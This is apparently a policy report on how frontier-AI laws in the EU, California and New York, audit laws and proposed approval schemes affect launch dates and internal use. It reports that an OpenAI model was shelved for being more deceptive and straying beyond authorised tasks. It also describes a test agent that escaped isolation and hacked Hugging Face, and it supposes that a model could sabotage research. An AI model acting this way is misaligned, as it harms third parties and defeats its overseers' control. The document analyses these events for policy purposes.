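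Stan says the responsible unit has 36 people. That is small next to the companies, but whether it is enough depends on the workload. If ten companies each filed three Model Reports a year, the unit would have 1.2 staff-years for each report if it did nothing else. That is enough to read a report closely and repeat some of the tests. But the staff also have to deal with updated reports, incidents, complaints and missing documents, and a single serious investigation could occupy many of them for months.

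### How large the fines can be

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for the disclosure statement |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day without a disclosure statement |
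| Maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue needs two more days to finish its launch documents and would lose $5 million for each day it waits, or $10 million in total. If California counted the missing report as one violation, launching without it would cost at most $1 million in fines there, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. In the EU, even a 2% chance of the maximum fine would cost $12 million on average, more than waiting would.

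These are maximums, and actual fines could be much lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and whether the fine is proportionate. California's penalty also depends on severity. But the California total could grow if the state counted each false statement or each release as a separate violation. For example, the Midas Project's September allegation covers three releases, so counting by release could lead to $3 million in penalties.

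For a company that breaks the state laws, an investigation and its findings would probably do more harm than the fine. An investigation exposes internal records, and an official finding that the company misled people about safety could put off business customers and invite other lawsuits. These harms are harder to predict than the fine, and they deter flagrant breaches more than small delays that few people notice.

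### What California's audit laws change

An auditor could check facts that a system card or saved web page can't establish, such as whether evaluators tested the version the developer released. An early draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The legislature also dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust the law through regulations. Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature instead, as FPF's *California's SB 53* explains.

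Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to hire an auditor. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 is voluntary and that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving verification organisations. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Moses also reports that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register, starting in 2029. The registry must be running by 1 January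 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

A developer launching in February 2027 therefore has no approved California auditor to hire, and no duty to hire one. Illinois will require its first yearly audits in 2028, before California's registry has to open, so auditors in Illinois may have to start work with less official guidance about independence than they would have a year later.

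An executive order of 18 September directed California's agencies to implement the audit laws faster and to develop recommendations on compulsory verification and on auditors who work inside companies. The independent testing that the state proposed in November could delay a release if it became law and the tester had to finish before the release.

### Carnegie's assessment of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It was published on 10 November, about a year after the law passed. Scott Singer of Carnegie was the lead writer in a group of thirteen.

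The Carnegie analysis sees SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. The analysis calls the law a "critical first step" and holds that more should follow.

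They say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort reports of AI incidents. It also needs more capacity for independent evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. More detailed frameworks would directly help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the state would have to avoid pushing companies towards vaguer promises that are safer to make.

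The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends the basic approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Critics accept some of this but think the approach lacks verification. ARI made that objection before the law took effect. Moses adds that developers still write most of the disclosures themselves and that no law sets a safety standard a model must meet before release.

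Evidence from the first year supports the critics on verification. Both allegations against OpenAI came from a small non-profit comparing public documents, and neither has led to an announced SB 53 penalty. But disclosure had modest success. The non-profit could make its allegations only because the frameworks and system cards were public, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of a rule that it could previously have changed or ignored with little legal risk.

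Another weakness is that California's disclosure and enforcement rules do not cover every incident. The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside them, and the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company revealed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks this gap was a mistake. By August, OpenAI was also asking California for a stronger law.

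Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, but a reader might still give somewhat more weight to its list of gaps than to its general approval of the law.

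## Measuring the effect on launch dates and internal use

Developers rarely publish the dates that would show how long they held back a finished model to complete its documents. Outsiders can compare when a model launched in different regions, and when its safety report came out relative to its launch. There is little evidence so far from these comparisons that the new documentation duties have delayed launches, but a delay that affected every market at once would not show up in them. A longer wait might also create a safety risk, because the developer can use the model internally in the meantime.

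### The study of 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

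Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The 68 cases seem to count the two markets separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model kept out of both markets would therefore be counted twice.

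The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold its future multimodal models from the EU because of privacy law but still offered the text-only Llama 3.1 there, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies.

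GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. Euronews (2026) lists the Act among the laws that companies most often cite when a product comes late to Europe, along with data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act. Both findings can be true, because a company that wants a law weakened has a reason to blame it. But GovAI also had to rely on what companies disclosed, so its attributions are best read as informed guesses.

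Delays probably became rarer over time, though the evidence covers a short period. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. At the study's average pace of 47 releases a year, there would have been about 20 releases in those months. If each still had an 11% chance of a delay in the EU, the chance of all 20 arriving there on time would have been about 10% (0.89^20).

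In those months, developers released some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw models it had already released. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

### Delays that a regional comparison misses

The study can detect a delay only if a model reaches one region later than another. In the launch calendar for January 2027, the faster developer waits for its European assessment and launches everywhere on 15 February instead of 25 January. This delay of 21 calendar days would count as zero in GovAI's data because American and European customers would get the model at the same time.

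This gap is serious because the AI Act could plausibly delay launches worldwide. Many developers prefer a single launch date, and some use one safety framework for Europe and the American states. The American baseline has also included these duties since California's law took effect in January 2026. If the Californian report delayed a launch in every market, the comparison would not show that delay either.

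The study is also limited by its dates, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the AI Office could not enforce them during any of it. A required document can hardly delay a company that is willing to launch without it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's training summary. A study of the same length starting in August 2026 could get different results.

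The headline percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a major one. The most consequential delay was probably that of Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late while the model ranked highest on an index of AI capabilities. Developers in the EU could use the model through the API from the first day, so a model described as "delayed in Europe" may have been delayed for only one way of getting access.

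### European launches since enforcement began

OpenAI introduced its "dots" on 29 September 2026, eight weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. A dot is an agent that keeps working on a user's tasks between conversations, with its own cloud computer. Individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not use one at first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they got access 64 days later, on 2 December, when OpenAI also opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) gives the same date for the UK.

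The AI Act's duties on models probably didn't cause this delay. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the EU market since 3 September. European customers with a Business Premium account could use dots from the start, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). The Model Report doesn't depend on which subscription a customer has. New tools can require an updated report, but the update would have been due before business customers got the tools. The delay also covered two countries outside the EU.

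OpenAI doesn't seem to have given a reason for the exclusion. It could be due to data protection or consumer law, since dots read personal email and calendars, or to ordinary product limits. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it opened dots to the cheaper plan. That explains the lower price better than it explains the European delay.

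OpenAI's competitors have been slower to bring similar products to Europe. Meta launched its Muse agent in September, but only in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By early December, neither Muse nor Anthropic's Claude Duet, which was still a research preview, had reached European consumers. These delays also involve agents with access to people's accounts, which raise legal questions that a language model alone does not.

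The models themselves have launched more smoothly in Europe. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide on 7 October, and its release notes for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra mention no European exclusion. This is some evidence that Europe was not excluded, because the notes do list regional limits elsewhere, such as a personal finance feature that works only in the United States.

### Safety reports before and after the laws

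If the laws are changing behaviour, reports that used to come out after launch should now come out at launch. Two launches in 2025 give a baseline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March and published the first model card for it three weeks later. xAI published one for Grok 4 six weeks after launch.

| Model | Launch | Public safety report | Delay of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
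| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

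The pattern is consistent with the laws having helped, but it doesn't prove that they did. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, so we would expect its 2026 cards to be on time even without a law. Google and xAI improved before any of the three laws required a public report at launch. The European duties that applied in November 2025 concerned a confidential report to the AI Office, and California's law didn't take effect for another six weeks. The companies may have been preparing for California's law or responding to public criticism of the earlier launches.

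The late reports also give a rough upper limit on the delay that a launch-day rule would have caused. If California's law had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish its report by 25 March or delay the launch. If Google could not have worked any faster, the launch would have slipped by 22 days. But it could have put more people on the report or published a shorter one, so the delay would probably have been much smaller. The same reasoning gives a limit of 42 days for Grok 4. Both limits hold only if the tests behind each report were finished by the time it came out.

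The laws may have affected what companies write more than when they launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

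Before the laws, companies varied widely in how well they kept their voluntary commitments. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page from the EA Crux Project, summarises an assessment of 16 companies, which had kept about 53% of their commitments on average, with a range from 17% to 83%. A legal minimum should matter most for the companies at the bottom of the range. GovAI's four companies and those behind the launches in the table are mostly at the top, so they are unlikely to show the largest effect.

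### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest case of a cancelled launch since enforcement began, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after internal safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, unfinished documents had nothing to do with the decision.

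OpenAI cited its own standards and no legal duty. Its release notes also suggest that paperwork was not a hidden cause. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and a company that could document two models from the same series could presumably have documented a third.

The law might still have mattered indirectly. If the test results had crossed a limit in OpenAI's framework, releasing the model could have violated California law as well as company policy. Asking which of the two stopped the launch would then make little sense. OpenAI's public statements don't indicate whether the results crossed such a limit.

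The length of this delay is also unclear. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, so a study like GovAI's would not include it. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better Astra model.

### Other causes of delay

Other launches and training runs in 2026 slowed down for reasons that someone could easily mistake for documentation.

| Event | Effect | Reported cause |
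|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June | Started as a limited preview | Request from the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Some internal work paused | Critical cyber rating under OpenAI's own framework |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two-week pause; largest planned run on hold | Safety concerns about its latest models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | October release cancelled | Results of alignment tests |
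| Dots for European consumers, September | 64 days later than in the US | Not stated |

OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the limited release of GPT-5.6, according to its announcement, as quoted by the technology company Proton. No law required the limited release, but it affected access more visibly than any of the documents did.

OpenAI has also said that its own stronger security protections for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Such a delay affects every market and begins months before launch. If it happens in the same year as a new law, a simple comparison of launch dates before and after the law would wrongly attribute the delay to the law.

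### Whether waiting makes internal use riskier

A law that delays a model's launch but doesn't restrict internal use could have the perverse effect of lengthening the period of hidden use. The developer's staff often use a model long before release, perhaps to write code or help train its successor. Outside researchers can't examine the model during that time, and the public may not know it exists.

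Suppose staff start using a model on 1 December and the company releases it on 15 February instead of 25 January. Hidden use lasts 76 days instead of 55, which is 38% longer. If the company repeats this pattern with a new model every 90 days, it will have an unreleased model in use 84% of the time instead of 61%.

This calculation assumes that the whole company uses the model freely before launch. A developer can instead restrict access until the tests are finished, as OpenAI did when it paused some work involving Astra. Launching sooner lets outsiders study the model, but it also gives attackers access to it, and the company's staff keep using it alongside the next model.

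The value of a delay depends mostly on how the extra time is used. If evaluators spend 15 more days testing the model, they may find a weakness before millions of people have access. Hidden use grows by the same amount if a tested model waits 15 days while staff finish a report, but the public gets much less in return. Concern about hidden use is therefore a good reason to let developers write documents during testing, but a weaker reason to shorten the testing.

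### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of the hacking ability of an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The company had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but the agent got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted several days.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). According to the letter, OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely. None of the fifteen was from a state with a frontier AI law, and they instead cited possible breaches of consumer protection and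 data privacy law.

The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. It is weaker evidence that a longer wait before release is dangerous, because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to selected partners. The attack also came from a safety test that the company would have needed to run however soon it planned to launch.

Testing can be a risky form of internal use, because evaluators often work with weakened safeguards. The agent in this test ran without some of the usual filters against hacking. Longer testing of this kind creates more opportunities for an accident.

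Rushing the tests could be worse, though. The attorneys general cite a report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, so fast and with so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Running tests in parallel is one of the main ways to shorten the time to launch. If staff can't supervise them all, a company might be safer running fewer at a time and launching later.

A developer that met the demand to stop testing by ending all its advanced hacking tests would avoid repeating this accident, but it would know less about the model it was about to sell. Under the Code, it might then have to delay the launch, find another way to test the model, or allow a much larger safety margin.

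### OpenAI asks for rules before release

SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

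The proposal may fit the July incident too closely. That definition would not cover a model that quietly sabotaged its developer's own research, although such a model could be just as dangerous. Still, monitoring would address a weakness that reporting rules can't fix, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. A Business Insider journalist suggested more cynically that the request lets OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and take credit for slowing them down.

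Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules would cost smaller competitors more and could protect OpenAI's lead, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. Most start-ups would be exempt if the rules applied only to large frontier developers, as SB 53's heavier duties do.

Monitoring would run during training and testing, so it wouldn't necessarily add a step just before launch. It could still slow development by using computing power and staff time, and a company that detected an incident would probably have to stop and investigate. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and the state doesn't seem to have adopted it.

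### Officials may know more than the public

Some legal duties already apply to a model before its release, including the duty to notify the Commission, the Code's rule on acceptable risks and California's summaries of risk from internal use. Andrš (2026) goes further in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that a model may fall under the AI Act even if its developer never releases it publicly.

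The AI Office also talks to developers informally. The European Commission says the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025 about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and that it prefers to check compliance this way. Officials could use these talks to ask about an unreleased model without waiting for its Model Report.

These duties make internal use before launch less hidden, but they leave large gaps, and the public sees almost none of what officials receive. In July, the victim noticed the attack before the company did and, as far as is known, before any regulator did.

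*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favors separate, regularly scheduled reports on internal use over a section in each system card. A system card section is convenient, but it comes out only when the company releases a model. With regular reports, a later launch would no longer delay public information about the company's internal models, which removes much of the case against a longer interval before launch.

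### The dates that would reveal an effect

A before-and-after comparison of launches would need far more data than exists. Suppose the pre-release interval has a standard deviation of 30 days across models, and a law adds 15 days to it. With ten launches before the law and ten after it, the standard error of the difference is about 13 days (30 × √(2/10)), almost as large as the effect. A researcher would need about 63 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. By the time developers had released that many frontier models, the models would have changed in many other ways.

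Detailed dates for each launch would be more useful than a large number of launches.

| Date | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| End of the main training run | When the pre-release interval began |
| First internal use, and by how many staff | How long outsiders knew little about a model in use |
| Freeze of the release candidate | When tests of the final version could start |
| Last test result used in the decision | Whether testing or writing took longer |
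| Servers and product ready | Whether the launch was waiting for anything else |
| Each document finished and filed | Whether a document was the last step |
| Launch in each region | Whether the delay was regional or worldwide |

Suppose a developer's product was ready on 29 January, its last test ended on 5 February, its Model Report was finished on 12 February, and the model came out on 15 February. After the product was ready, testing took five business days, and the decision and the writing took five more. All ten days count as legal delay only if the developer would otherwise have launched as soon as the product was ready. Checking this requires the developer's original launch plan, or at least its usual testing time before the law applied.

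Comparing models could help separate the effects of the laws. If developers took equally long to prepare systemic-risk models above and below California's threshold, the state reports probably would not be causing delays. Researchers could also compare Code signatories with Meta, which did not sign, although one company is a poor control group.

Outsiders can't yet measure how documentation duties affect launch dates and internal use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only seven developers disclosed the stages of a model's release, such as internal use, trusted testers and general availability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that test reports include a timeline from running the tests to publishing the results, and state whether the tested version differed from the released one. Developers already have most of these dates in their project records. Publishing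 them six months after launch would give competitors little they could use, and the AI Office could ask for them sooner.

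## Estimating what an approval requirement would add

The EU, California and New York let a developer launch once its documents are finished. If a developer also needed an authority's consent, the wait would depend on officials as well as its own staff. China already has such a requirement for some AI services. The United States improvised one in 2026, and bills now in Congress could make one permanent.

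### A 30-day review during testing or after it

The table adds a review of 30 calendar days to the January 2027 launch calendar, in which testing ends on 5 February and the documents are finished on 12 February.

| Review | Review ends | Earliest launch | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 February | – |
| Starts with the tests on 11 January | 10 February | 15 February | None |
| Starts on 11 January, but officials also get ten business days with the finished documents | 26 February | 1 March | 14 days |
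| Starts when the documents are finished | 14 March | 15 March | 28 days |

The overlapping review would add no time to the developer's schedule, but officials would have only three business days with the complete test results and would have to answer before the developer had made its own decision. The third row is probably the most useful compromise, because officials learn about the model and its tests in January and then check the final results in February.

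A developer that needed until 8 March for product work anyway would lose only seven days to the review in the last row.

Questions from officials can lengthen the wait. If they ask one on day 20 of the later review and the developer takes ten days to answer, the review period would end on 24 March if the clock pauses, or on 13 April if it restarts from zero.

An approval requirement also makes it harder to change the release candidate late, because the approval applies to a particular version. A developer that found a better or safer version in the last week of the review might launch the older one to avoid filing again. Letting officials review only the changes would reduce this problem.

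### Queues, deadlines and silence

An office can meet a legal review period only if someone is free to do the review. Suppose an office can finish four reviews a month and filings arrive irregularly. Under a standard queueing formula, the average time from filing to answer, in months, is 1 ÷ (4 − filings per month). The average is one month with three filings a month, two and a half months with 3.6, and ten months with 3.9.

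The formula is rough, since it assumes a single queue with random arrivals and review times, but the steep rise in delay near full capacity is realistic. GovAI's four companies released about 47 models a year, or 3.9 a month, though many of those would be too small to need approval. Still, an office that seemed adequately staffed could build up a long queue. Adding enough staff to finish five reviews a month would cut the average from ten months to less than one.

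A review deadline shortens the wait only if missing it has a consequence. If silence counts as consent after 30 days, the developer can launch on day 30 even if an understaffed office hasn't read the file. If silence counts as refusal or has no legal effect, the developer keeps waiting, and understaffing makes the delay longer.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework that would require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models voluntarily. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

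### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public in mainland China a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials interpret that phrase broadly, so it covers most public chatbots.

The older algorithm rules allow a company to file within ten working days after its service starts. For generative AI, however, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has in practice required companies to complete a separate filing before a public launch. This filing works much like a licence. The provincial office examines the application, then passes it to the national office.

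The application includes a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also get access to the service so they can question the model themselves. A technical document from 2024 sets numerical minimums:

- at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions
- a manual check of at least 4,000 random items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable
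- a test on at least 1,000 questions, with acceptable answers to 90%
- separate sets of questions that the model should refuse and should not refuse.

A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and similar harms, so they are a poor guide to how long a review of cyberattack or biological risks would take. They do show that an authority can ask for samples it can run itself, which the EU's Model Report only partly provides.

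The evidence on waiting times is limited. Under the algorithm rules, officials have 30 working days, or six weeks, to deal with a complete application, but that deadline doesn't clearly cover the whole generative AI procedure. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed its first review without a clear explanation and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. The five and a half months between the two releases include product work and a period before the rules existed, so they are at most a loose upper limit on the delay caused by approval.

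Official counts show how much the system can process, but not how long each applicant waits. The CAC reported 238 completed filings in 2024, about 20 a month. At that rate, a queue of 80 applications would mean a wait of about four months.

Many releases fall outside the procedure. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use or services sold only abroad. An app built on a model that has already been filed usually needs only a lighter registration. However, the measures expressly include services supplied through an API.

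The measures regulate services, so publishing a model's weights for download doesn't by itself seem to require a filing. A Chinese developer can therefore release the weights worldwide while its own chatbot waits for approval. This is a large gap if the concern is a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

### Informal approval in the United States

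In 2026 the US government began to influence release dates without a licensing law. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but that day it began a limited preview instead, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The approval therefore took at least 12 days from the planned launch date.

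The twelve-day wait was short compared with the reported Chinese case, but this is only one example, and OpenAI had shown officials the model before 26 June. No published deadline limited the wait. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But ten days later the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, so a developer had good reason to treat a government request as more than a suggestion.

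The think tank objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which standards a model had to meet or whether officials treated competitors equally. The think tank does believe the government may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

### The bills before Congress

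OpenAI openly supported federal licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but attention later moved to published safety frameworks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require government testing before release. By December 2026, Congress had three more detailed proposals.

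| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced 3 December | Revised version of a July bill | Discussion draft |
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | In the July text, training above 10^26 operations | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |
| Who checks | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
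| What can hold a launch | Approval is required | The government can block a dangerous model | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for the July version of FRONTIER, on the bill's text. The paper's comparison gives no review period for any of the bills, which is the figure a developer would most need for planning.

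MONITOR is the only one of the three that would make every covered developer wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the administration's informal practice into law. Because the bill relies on independent verification organisations, a model might have to wait in two queues, one for a verifier and one for the regulator. The total delay would depend as much on whether the two waits could overlap as on how long each lasted.

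In September, before introducing the bill, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Monitors already familiar with a model could shorten the final review considerably.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has changed since it was introduced in July. The July version defined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework and the company's practices kept catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defined this risk as acceptable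 if a model's expected benefits outweighed it.

None of this would require developers to get approval before each launch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft that required a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, as California does. The July text also lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment, which is nearly the opposite of the Chinese approach.

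The government could still stop a model in an emergency. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Because a model would stay on the market until officials acted, a shortage of staff would not delay ordinary launches as it could under a system that required approval first.

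Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November and promised to release the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three.

SAFE would have federal evaluators test models before a company deployed them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If it became law on 1 March 2027, routine testing would start on 1 September 2028.

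Each bill depends on institutions that barely exist. The July FRONTIER text gives a new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for frameworks and for licensing verifiers, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the text creates the post in one line of the definitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. That seems right for a rule that delays launches, since requiring a verifier's signature before there were enough verifiers would hold everyone up for a reason unrelated to safety.

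### Two bans that needed no approval

Neither California's SB 1047 nor New York's original RAISE bill required a developer to wait for an official's permission, though people often describe them as licensing schemes.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It could not have gone ahead if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance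 within 30 days after first use or release, so this filing would not have delayed either.

Most duties in the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied at deployment. A large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, send it to state officials, keep detailed test records and put safeguards in place. The bill defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, but the March 2026 amendment removed that ban.

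Both bans would have worked much like the Code's rule on acceptable risk, with a court judging the developer's decision afterwards. The delay to a launch could have ranged from nothing, for a model that tested well, to any length of time, for one that tested badly. Because "unreasonable" is vague, a cautious legal department might have asked for a few more weeks of tests on a borderline model. State legislators moved away from this approach partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the later state bills as more focused on transparency and less on liability.

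### Whether a waiting period is worth the time

Supporters of a waiting period want outsiders to see the evidence while it can still affect the launch. Under current laws, an official might not open a Model Report until millions of people have the model. A four-week wait would also be longer than any disclosed period of outside testing in 2026. But officials gain little from the time if they only read what the developer wrote. A review justifies a much longer delay if they or independent testers can run the model.

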